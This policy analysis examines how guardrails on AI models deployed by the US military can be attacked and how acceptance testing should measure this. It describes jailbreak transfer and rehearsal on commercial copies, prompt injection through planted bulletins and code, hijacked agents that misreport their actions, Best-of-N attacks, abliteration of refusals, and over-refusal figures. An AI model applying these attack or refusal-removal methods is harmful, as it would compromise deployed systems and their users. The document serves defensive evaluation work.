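Claude is missing from GenAI.mil because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over usage limits, not over Claude's own guardrails. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district judge ruled that this was "illegal and baseless", according to DefenseScoop. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains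 in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Press reports often call the terms Anthropic wanted "guardrails", but they would have restrained only the customer. They are separate from technical safeguards, which OpenAI still supplies while supporting "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil.

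### Speed and independent testing

Officials have mostly argued for speed. In a message to staff, Secretary Pete Hegseth called the launch of GenAI.mil "a giant step toward mass AI adoption" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Graham reports that the Pentagon's AI chief rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

Adopting AI quickly could also help security, because people who have no approved tool may paste sensitive text into a public chatbot, where the department has no control over it. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* refers to concerns about how the department's staff use commercial AI, and to a June 2026 warning from the department's counterintelligence agency. For an office worker summarizing a policy document, an isolated system is probably safer than a public one with the same imperfect guardrails.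 Congress accepted part of this reasoning in Section 1513, which requires the secretary to weigh the benefits of new security rules against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

The argument is weaker for agents that can act. A department's first chatbot mainly changes where people do their paperwork, but connecting an agent to a supply database gives outsiders a possible new route into that database. Waiting a few weeks to connect the agent keeps the old, safer arrangement in place for that time.

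Adversaries can adapt to guardrails faster than the department can field new models, although an unnamed official told DefenseScoop that it was putting new capabilities to use "faster than our adversaries can adapt". Nasr and colleagues' search often got past a guardrail in fewer than 100 queries. An adversary who can practice on a commercial version could have an attack ready before the military version opens. Replacing models quickly makes both old attacks and old test results less reliable.

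Vendors currently carry much of the responsibility for testing. Under federal purchasing rules, the government is to rely on the contractor to test a commercial service before offering it for acceptance. This is reasonable partly because OpenAI, for example, knows its own models and keeps its attacker, GPT-Red, internal, so no outside tester can match its test. But tests by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI found large differences between products, which shows that not every vendor makes the same effort. A vendor also chooses which attacks to run and when to stop, so even an honest vendor can report an attack success rate near zero for a guardrail that an adaptive attack would break.

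Critics want the government to do more of the checking itself. Gillibrand told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, urges CDAO to go beyond vendor-led pilots. It recommends standard safety thresholds during purchasing, a shared repository of benchmarks, repeated testing throughout a model's life, and red-teaming before deployment.

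Of these, red-teaming would add the most to what the department can learn about guardrails. Benchmarks in a shared repository are cheap and make products easy to compare, but they are static, and vendors would soon know what was in them. Repeated testing would address changes to models after accreditation, provided the testers also update their attacks.

The disagreement is largely about how long independent testing would delay a launch. The department and OpenAI spent more than six months preparing ChatGPT Mil. AutoRISE developed new jailbreak strategies in less than a day, but good testing would take considerably longer, because people have to adjust the attack programs to each product and check the successes by hand. The strongest attacks have taken months to develop. Much of this work could go on while DISA builds the environment, so for a product with a preparation period as long as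 ChatGPT Mil's, a first round of adaptive testing need not delay the launch much, if at all, though fixing the problems it finds might.

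## Whether civilian results apply to defense systems

Nearly all published attack success rates come from commercial products, research models and benchmarks of office work. A military system has vetted users and often a restricted network, which should make some attacks harder. But it also reads text written by hostile governments, which can practice attacks on the commercial version of the same model.

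### Insiders and stolen accounts

Civilian figures probably exaggerate the risk to a military system more for jailbreaks than for other attacks. Anyone can open an account on a public chatbot, and a suspended user can often open another. A GenAI.mil user needs an account from the department, which knows the user's name and can keep logs. Few people would send hundreds of suspicious requests under those conditions.

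The remaining attackers are insiders and thieves. An insider's gain from a jailbreak depends on what the model can access. Jailbreaking an assistant that can open only the files its user may open exposes no new files. If the assistant can search everyone's files and relies on its instructions to withhold some of them, a jailbreak could expose them all.

A foreign intelligence service with a stolen account can attack the model from the inside, using its replies as feedback, while the logs show the account owner's name. Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, argues that rapid adoption gives outsiders more credentials, stored projects and software connections to exploit. His essay has no figures on stolen accounts, but with 1.7 million users, even a theft rate of one account in 100,000 would give attackers 17 accounts.

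### Rehearsing on a commercial copy

An outsider with no account usually can't see how a military assistant responds to a planted document. This matters because the attackers in the test by Jain and colleagues seem to have gained mainly by learning from their failures.

The outsider can still get feedback from the public versions of the models on GenAI.mil. A rival state can refine a text on those versions and send the military only the finished one. Its success depends on transfer, which is how often an attack developed on one model succeeds on another.

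Attacks transfer well from strong models to weaker ones. *It's a TRAP!* (2025) tested injections against web agents, which operate websites for a user. Of the tasks in which an injection hijacked GPT-5, an average of 82.5% also ended in a hijack on the other models. The highest rate was 90%, on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Many injections that beat weaker models failed on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues found the same asymmetry, so a sensible attacker would test attacks on the most robust model available, whichever company made it.

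Jailbreaks should transfer even better between two versions of one model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak transfers more often if it works strongly on the first model and if the two models represent text in similar ways internally. Training the first model on the second one's answers to harmless requests made the two more similar, and jailbreaks developed on the first then transferred better. An attacker could therefore ask a commercial product about recipes and grammar, which no filter would flag, and then develop jailbreaks on a private model trained on the answers.

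Some evidence favors the defender, because attacks developed on one model do not always work on another. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models via Semantic Triggers* (2026) reports a 91% success rate for attacks moved from Qwen2.5-Max to DeepSeek R1 on one set of questions, but much weaker transfer between Qwen2.5-Max and OpenAI's o4-mini. Hofer and colleagues likewise found that strings optimized on small open models did not work on GPT-5. However, an attack that performs poorly in development may still work on the target. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, found several methods that succeeded more often on the target than on the model used to develop the attack.

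Changing model versions helps the defender, at least for a while. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because the collection included attacks that had already beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than 400 attacks still worked on Gemini 3 Pro, though none had been developed against it.

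Some military models are built on open-weight ones, which makes it easier to rehearse attacks against them. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), the American company Scale AI built Defense Llama on Meta's open Llama model, and Chinese developers adapted a Llama model for military use as ChatBIT. Anyone with the base model's parameters can run gradient attacks on it, although further training may stop some of those attacks from transferring to the military version. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a military model that runs on portable devices with no network connection. An adversary can't query it from outside, but can download gpt-oss-20b, the public OpenAI model it is built on.

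None of these studies measured whether attacks that work on a public product also work on a military version of it. The military version may have its own instructions, filters and tools, and an attacker who had perfected an attack on the public product would have to get past them on the first try.

### Reading what an adversary wrote

Vetting users does little against prompt injection, because the attacker does not need to log in. A closed network also does little if staff bring outside documents into it.

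An ordinary company can reduce the risk by letting its assistant read mail only from trusted senders. Intelligence analysts can't limit their sources this way, because their job is to read foreign news, social media posts and captured files. The people who write this material may know that American analysts will read it. Logistics staff depend on notices from ports, carriers and foreign suppliers, and an adversary could forge or alter any of them.

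Crawford, Phillips and McClure, in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026), tested a military version of this problem at the Naval Postgraduate School. Their agent examined unknown programs and reported what each one did, as a malware analyst would. The researchers planted text inside a program without changing how it ran, using an evolutionary search to find wording that made the agent describe a completely different program. Attacks developed on the small model Qwen3-8B also worked on the much larger gpt-oss-120b, though the researchers had run no search on that model.

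The experiment used only four tiny programs, none of them real malware, and the researchers expect that a human analyst would easily spot the planted text. But an organization that buys such an agent to save analysts' time may not have anyone check the programs.

### One planted document in two systems

Suppose a foreign intelligence service plants instructions in a shipping bulletin on a public website. A logistics officer asks a summarizing assistant whether a port can take a delivery next week, and the assistant reads the bulletin along with 39 other documents.

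An officer might use an assistant to summarize 40 bulletins. A false bulletin would add one false claim, which the other 39 might contradict. A successful injection can also make the assistant ignore those 39, so the officer reads that a port is open but not that several sources reported it closed. At worst, this leads to a bad decision, perhaps sending a ship to the wrong place in a crisis. For that to happen, the officer still has to believe the summary and act on it, and the officer can check the sources first.

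If the officer uses an agent that can also search shared files, change supply orders and send messages, the same bulletin could make the agent redirect the shipment itself and then report that everything is in order.

| | Summarizing assistant | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| What the planted text can change | The summary | The summary, supply orders, files and messages |
| What must happen before harm occurs | Someone believes the summary and acts on it | Possibly nothing more |
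| Theft of data | Difficult if the assistant can't contact outsiders | Possible if any tool can reach an outsider |
| Spread to other systems | Someone has to pass the summary on | The agent can write the instructions into shared files |
| Repair | Correct the summary and warn its readers | Find and reverse every change |

An isolated network makes it harder to steal data but doesn't stop an agent from corrupting records inside it. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) warns that the effects of one injection could spread through models that several military organizations share, but it doesn't test this experimentally. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that injections have developed from single tricks into multistep attacks that resemble malware.

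Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, have demonstrated one of the worst outcomes, in which an agent runs an attacker's commands on the user's computer. They had popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check untrusted code for security problems, and instructions planted in the code made the agents run the commands.

The damage from a successful attack depends on what the model is used for as well as on its tools. A false summary that reaches a commander choosing a target could lead to deaths, while an agent that can only book training rooms could do little harm.

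### Refusing legitimate military requests

Guardrails can also fail by blocking people who should get an answer. Soldiers have ordinary reasons to ask about explosives, terrorist tactics and weapons, and commercial developers train their models to limit answers on all three.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured how often language models answer military questions. The researchers work at EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so has an interest in the result. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7% of them, the highest rate among 31 public models. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.0% and GPT-5.2 4.2%.

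The veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals, so these rates don't reflect everyday work. The researchers also tested the public versions of the models, and a vendor may loosen the guardrails for a military customer. Some of the blocking may be easy to undo. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave blank replies to 12.8% of the questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to a separate filter that an operator could presumably remove.

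Refusals that come from training are harder to remove. EdgeRunner trained gpt-oss-20b on military material to make EdgeRunner 20B, and both models answered just 3.0% of the questions. The military training barely changed the refusals, which is a small reason to expect that some attacks on the public model would also work on the military one.

The researchers then tried abliteration, a way of editing a model's parameters directly. The program records the model's internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and subtracts one average from the other:

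r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result is a direction in the model's internal space that is associated with refusing. The program scales r to length 1 and removes that direction from selected matrices of parameters:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W.

Matrices edited this way can no longer change the model's activations along r. In practice, the program adjusts how strongly it edits each layer. The table shows four of the resulting versions, and its last two columns give the average relative change in test scores.

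| Edit to EdgeRunner 20B | Military questions answered | Harmful non-military prompts refused | Military tasks | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.3% | 95% | −0.3% | +0.1% |
| Moderate | 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Strong | 88.2% | 40% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| Very strong | 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% | −5.6% |

The moderate edit shows a favorable trade-off in the military columns, but it also made the model much more willing to answer harmful requests that have nothing to do with military work. This happens because the program finds the direction from general harmful prompts. FitzGerald and colleagues want military models to keep other safety behaviors, such as refusing to reveal personal information or help with impersonation. Abliteration is poorly suited to this, and they recommend training a military model without the unwanted refusals from the start.

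The tests measured refusals and accuracy, not resistance to planted instructions, so the effect on injections is uncertain. A model that rarely refuses may carry out a planted instruction that its earlier training would have led it to reject as dangerous. But many injections ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, which that training might not have blocked.

An adversary can also exploit overcautious models. When FitzGerald and colleagues had a language model grade the answers on its own, dangerous content sometimes triggered the grader's safety training, causing it to mark full answers as refusals. An adversary might similarly be able to make an assistant refuse to summarize a document by putting alarming text in it.

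### Experiments on military models and tasks

Other public tests of language models on military tasks mostly leave out the attacker. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns and colleagues (2026) put a static set of 519 questions based on military doctrine to 21 commercial models and found serious gaps in their safety for military use. *WARBENCH* (2026) gives nine models 136 military decisions and scores them on decision quality and legal violations. It heavily penalizes answers that consist entirely of disclaimers and never reach a decision. It also withholds some information at random to imitate the confusion of war, whereas an adversary would choose which facts to hide.

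The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a red-teaming program with a much more realistic design, but it covers other kinds of AI. In this 24-month program, called SABER, red teams attack autonomous ground and air vehicles under battlefield conditions. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), each exercise lasts at least seven days. The organizers vary how much the red team knows about its target, from full internals to almost nothing, and measure the computing power it uses. They also plan to experiment with how easily the defenders can notice an attack.

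All of this would suit a test of language models, but when a prospective bidder asked whether they were in scope, DARPA said no. Its program manager, Bastian, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that industry was already red-teaming language models but neglecting older kinds of machine learning. This division of work is reasonable, but it leaves much of the testing of language models to the companies that sell them.

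SABER's results may stay secret because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA has to approve anything they publish. The program is also fairly new. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. DARPA acknowledges in its program description that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

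Apparently nobody has published an attack success rate from an adaptive test of any language model that the US military has in service.

### Whether the published rates are too high or too low

The best argument that academic results overstate the risk is that researchers give attackers unusually good information. Unlike the participants in Dziemian's competition, a real attacker would first have to learn which tools a military agent has and what its files are called. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. A military attacker may also get only one chance with each document, and a failed attempt leaves written evidence.

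Some attacks need less information, though. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an injection that needed minimal changes from task to task. It caused policy violations in 58% of the tested behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Both models are old, but the result shows that an attacker doesn't always have to tailor the text closely to the target.

Some people think academic results understate the risk because a state can pay a team of attackers for years, whereas Dziemian's participants competed for $40,000 over three weeks. According to a 2026 commentary in Small Wars Journal, China's military formed a Cyberspace Force in 2024, and its strategy is to disable an enemy's decision-making networks. The commentary describes it as plausible that related research on attacking AI is already under way in China, but this is an inference from doctrine and from China's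 links between civilian and military research.

An attacker can also get many attempts from one planted document if many people's assistants read it. In Dziemian's competition, 0.5% of attempts on the most robust model succeeded. If a document worked at that rate and 500 assistants read it independently, the chance of at least one success would be about 92%. Real readings are not independent, so a document that succeeds on one assistant could succeed on hundreds of others running the same model.

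Civilian rates probably overstate how often jailbreaks by ordinary staff would succeed. For planted documents, the success rate per attempt may well be lower than in the competitions, but the attacker is more capable and a single success can do far more damage. The AI Now Institute concludes that agents are unfit for any national security work. One demonstration can't support a conclusion that broad, particularly for designs that prevent untrusted text from determining an agent's actions. The institute also advises against letting an agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. This narrower advice is easier to defend, and a buyer can follow it without knowing the exact success rate.

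## What an acceptance test would have to measure

Suppose a vendor reports that all 300 attacks in its test failed. The true success rate could still be above zero, because an attack that works one time in 100 has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row.

More generally, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

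(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If none of 300 test attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker with 500 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500). To show with the same confidence that this attacker had at most a 5% chance, a tester would need about 29,000 attempts with no successes.

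Some reports understate this uncertainty. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate a margin of error, draws new samples at random from the observed results. If every attempt failed, every new sample contains only failures, and the margin comes out as 0.0% to 0.0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, gives 3.6% as the exact upper limit for such a result.

### More attempts with the wrong attacks

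The 3/n limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. AgentDojo's standard attack failed against GPT-5 Mini in all 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used, which puts the upper limit on that attack's success rate at about 3.7%. Their adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. If the standard attack had failed in all of 8,000 attempts, its upper limit would have fallen to about 0.04%, but the adaptive search would still have succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

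A tester learns more from better attacks than from repeating old ones. An attack developed for one scenario can also work in others. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, red-teamers developed attacks on some of the office tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The same attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, chat and banking settings.

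### How success grows with attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help a simple attack. A program scrambled some letters in a harmful request, changed the capitalization at random and submitted the result, repeating this with new random changes until the model answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when each was submitted once, unaltered, 41% within 100 altered versions and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, a run with 100 versions per request cost $9 and got answers to half of the requests.

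Whether an attack works depends largely on chance. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted a prompt that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time. A tester who tries each attack once will miss many that work occasionally.

For a single request, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The average success rate over many requests rises much more slowly with k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to a small number of very hard requests that take far more attempts than the others to succeed.

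Suppose an attempt succeeds 10% of the time in one scenario and 0.1% of the time in another. The average is about 5%, which over 100 independent attempts predicts at least one success more than 99% of the time. But the attacker's actual chance of succeeding within 100 attempts is almost 100% in the first scenario and only 9.5% in the second, an average of 55%. A buyer who has only the 5% figure can't tell that the guardrails will almost certainly fail in one scenario and probably hold in the other.

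Testing every scenario thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have tried to forecast large budgets from small ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts at each request and predicted the share that an attacker would get answered within 1,000. Their main formula is

S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α,

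where S(n) is the share of requests answered within n attempts. The exponent α depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty. For example, if an attacker gets 40% of requests answered within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 70%.

These forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, was off by 12 points. Feng and colleagues also found that the best attack depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random misspelling did worse than a specially trained attack program on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. Within 1,000 attempts, misspelling got answers to 93% of requests and the trained program to 75%.

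A test with hundreds of queries can also miss failures that appear among the far larger number a product handles in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk by measuring how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it has not yet done so, and extrapolating from the ten most dangerous. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but too rough to show that a system meets a strict limit.

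Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent drifts as attempts increase. In Biroli's model, a forecast with a fixed exponent would understate the attacker's success over many attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that some harmful requests worked on nearly every attempt while many never worked in 100. The smooth curve used by Feng and colleagues fits this pattern badly. After 100 failures, a tester still can't tell whether a request never works or works once in 1,000 attempts.

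These forecasts all assume an attacker who keeps drawing from the same set of attacks. One who learns from failures or finds a stronger method can do much better. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random changes alone, but only 274 when they added a second jailbreaking technique. A forecast is therefore best treated as a minimum, and an acceptance test should run adaptive attacks for the whole query budget.

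### Who attacks, and with what

A defense program's requirement should begin with a written threat model. NIST has drafted a vocabulary that a contract could use. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. It focuses on agents and is open for comment until December 18, 2026 (NIST, 2026). Shared terms would reduce the confusion between jailbreaks and prompt injections. The buyer still has to decide what attacker's budget to assume and what failure rate to accept.

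The contract should also require the vendor to explain every guardrail to the testers, in line with Kerckhoffs's rule. Vendors reasonably worry that the details will leak, but the department can address this by using cleared testers and confidentiality terms.

Both programs and people should attack the system. A reasonable minimum for the program is 800 queries per scenario, the limit that Nasr and colleagues used, with at least three fresh starts because results vary so much between runs. The people should include specialists who have broken similar products, and they should have weeks to try. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a guardrail never proves it robust, so how much a pass means depends on how hard the testers tried.

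Testers also need to check that their attack program works. They should run it first on a system they know to be weak, and then on the product with its guardrails switched off. If it fails on the weak system, its failure against the guarded product is almost no evidence that the guardrails work.

### What to count

The main result should be a curve showing the share of scenarios broken within 1, 10, 100 and 800 queries. A single figure doesn't show whether the attacker needed one lucky document or a long campaign. The report should also list results for each scenario so the buyer can find the weak ones.

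Scenarios also differ in how much harm they involve. CAISI's 57% success rate is an average over five planted tasks. These included sending a harmless email to a stranger, downloading and running a malicious program, and, in the most elaborate task, stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and then sending a ransom demand. Running the malicious program had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks. File theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it because it would do much more damage than a stray email. A buyer should set a separate limit for each kind of harm, so that a low rate on one can't offset a high rate on another.

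The tester should measure utility and false alarms on the same configuration used in the attack tests, because a guardrail that doesn't reduce one model's utility can greatly reduce another's. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Spotlighting left Gemini 2.5 Pro's utility almost unchanged but lowered Llama 3.3's from 57% to 39%. If a vendor reported robustness from one model and utility from the other, the combined results would not describe any actual product.

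People should check every reported success and a random sample of the failures. False successes can make a guardrail look stronger than it is. Hughes and colleagues' program stopped trying a request once an automated judge reported success. When human reviewers later rejected some of those successes, the requests counted as failures even though the program had attempts left, so some models appeared to have reached a limit that wasn't real. The test scenarios can also contain errors. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, including fixing bugs in its scenarios.

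The test report should also include the margin of error. CAISI has published statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in AI test results, and recommends them to buyers as well as developers. It demonstrated them on 22 models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, with no attacker involved. The methods would therefore need adapting to a test in which each attempt depends on the previous one.

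### Static tests and retests

Static tests are still useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness (regression testing). They use few enough resources to run every night. A failure is a clear warning, but passing should never count toward acceptance.

Official guidance says more about fixed benchmarks than about attacks. CAISI asked for comments on draft practices for benchmark tests of language models in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-teaming and tests of safeguards, so an evaluator could follow it without attacking the product.

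ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, a four-stage method for organizations to design their own tests. Such a test would include adaptive attacks only if the organization chose to add them.

Any change to the model, filter, standing instructions or tools should trigger a retest. A small change might need only the regression set and a few days of adaptive attacks, while a new model needs the full test. The Federation of American Scientists notes that experts have not agreed on how often to retest a system already in use. Retesting every six months would be a sensible starting point, even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers improve.

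### A worked decision

A hypothetical logistics office wants to buy an agent to summarize shipping bulletins. Each summary draws on 40 bulletins, some from foreign websites. The agent can also email files and update a shared table of port conditions. The vendor reports that none of 300 known prompt injections succeeded.

The office assumes that its attacker is a foreign intelligence service that knows the design, can plant one bulletin and can practice on the commercial version. It sets acceptable failure rates before testing starts. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) recommends fixing such rates in the master plan for testing. Apollo proposed this for tests of whether a model misbehaves on its own, but it applies here too, because officials who have already seen the results may be tempted to choose a rate that the product meets.

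The office allows attackers to produce a false summary in at most 30% of scenarios, because its officers must open the original bulletins before acting. The limit is 5% for emailing a file to an outsider or changing the table. The upper end of the margin of error must be within each limit, so with 100 scenarios per goal, a 5% limit allows at most one success.

False alarms also need a limit, because they add up over the 40 bulletins in each summary. If the office wants no more than about 5% of summaries to lose a genuine bulletin, the filter can wrongly flag only about 0.13% of genuine bulletins, since 1 − (1 − 0.0013)^40 is about 5%.

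The table shows the number of scenarios, out of 100 for each goal, in which the testers succeed.

| Attacker's goal | Program, 10 queries | Program, 100 queries | Program, 800 queries | Program or people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the summary false | 2 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Email a file to an outsider | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Change the shared table | 1 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

The agent completes 92% of legitimate tasks with its guardrails on and 94% with them off. The filter wrongly flags 5 of 10,000 genuine bulletins, which is within the limit. But the agent fails on both emailing files and changing the table, so the office cannot accept it as delivered.

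The vendor offers a stricter filter setting that lowers the number of file thefts from 7 to 3. The office declines it because 3 thefts are still too many and the stricter filter flags 1.5% of genuine bulletins. At that rate, about 45% of summaries would lose at least one bulletin.

It decides to restrict the agent instead. An administrator removes the email tool and makes the table read-only through ordinary account permissions, which planted text can't change. The testers then repeat the attacks on the summaries and succeed in 19 of 100 scenarios. The upper limit is about 27%, so the restricted agent passes.

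The office accepts the agent for background reading and forbids staff to redirect a shipment on the basis of a summary alone. The 30% limit is sensible only if officers open the bulletins. If they stop opening them in a crisis, when time is short, the office should not use the agent then. If the office needed an agent that updates the table itself, it would have to reject this one and ask for a different design, perhaps one in which a person approves each change.

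### How much credit guardrails deserve

Some security specialists would skip most of this test and remove the tools at the start. In January 2026, CAISI published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asking the public how to secure agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes the replies. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all wanted at least one layer of enforcement that follows fixed rules and operates outside the model. Other respondents cited adaptive attacks with success rates above 90% as a reason not to count a model's refusals as a control.

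Permissions are easy to check, but they work best against harmful actions. In the logistics example, removing the tools completely stopped file theft but not false summaries, which no permission setting could have prevented. Strict limits also make a system less useful, as the tests of CaMeL showed.

Others would credit a guardrail for the extra work it causes an attacker. The best argument for this is the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, in which the time to a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. TechNet (2026), an industry group's comment to NIST, similarly recommends combining fixed controls with defenses that rely on a model's reasoning, because no single control guarantees security. Extra work deters casual attackers and gives monitoring more failed attempts to detect.

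But the effort an attack takes can fall suddenly when someone publishes a jailbreak or automates the search for one. A buyer who gives a guardrail credit for making attacks harder should therefore record who measured that effort and when, and let the credit expire at the next retest. The buyer should not use the credit to justify a tool that could cause serious harm.

Advocates of speed point out that delay has drawbacks too. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* argues that many government agencies could gain enormous value from agents but don't deploy them because of a risk-averse culture and fears about security. It also calls for the public and private sectors to work together on the security problems. A bolder argument is that agencies should field agents now and rely on monitoring to catch attacks.

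Monitoring suits tools whose mistakes are easy to reverse. It is a poor substitute for testing when an attacker can practice elsewhere, because a planted document may then work the first time, leaving no failed attempts to notice.

The best policy is to use permissions to limit what an agent can do, and to use measured attack rates to assess the risks that permissions can't remove, mainly false text and jailbreaks. Monitoring should start on the first day of use, but it should not replace permissions or attack testing. A chatbot that only rewrites its user's own text could go into service after a short test, but an agent that moves supplies should first go through the full test.

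### Cost, and who should do the testing

The logistics test is affordable. The attack program would start three times on each of 300 scenarios and make up to 800 queries per start, for a maximum of 720,000 queries. At an assumed five cents per query, that would cost $36,000. Ten specialists working 80 hours each at $150 an hour would add $120,000, bringing the total to $156,000. This excludes checking the results and adapting the attack program, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the Pentagon's AI contracts of up to $200 million.

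The department couldn't realistically repeat the acceptance test for each of the hundreds of thousands of agents that staff have built. It could instead test a few standard combinations of tools and data, and let staff build any agent that uses a combination that passed.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding $10 million to the department's budget for testing and research, mainly for benchmarks, technical staff and simulated environments. That sum would pay for about 60 tests of this size. The federation also wants the department's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to do the red-teaming before the department awards a contract, because government testers can use classified knowledge of adversaries that vendors lack. That is a good reason for the government to lead the test, though it should hire outside specialists too. Testing before the award also gives the buyer more bargaining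 power, since a vendor has less reason to fix a weakness once it has the contract.

### Whether any system could pass

The most serious objection to an acceptance test is that every product would fail it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants in the 2026 competition on planted instructions successfully attacked all 13 models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a news report in which OpenAI says that prompt injection may never be "solved" for agents that browse the web.

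The buyer sets a limit on successful attacks for each kind of harm rather than requiring zero, so the objection is not decisive. The buyer can also change what the agent is able to do. The logistics agent, for example, failed with its email tool and passed without it. Attack success rates also differed sharply among the 13 models, so a buyer could choose a safer product even if none is completely safe.

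Some proposed uses would fail the test with every product now on sale. A likely example is an agent that reads foreign websites, searches sensitive files and sends messages without approval. That would be a valid result, and the department could keep doing the work as it does now until a safer design is available.
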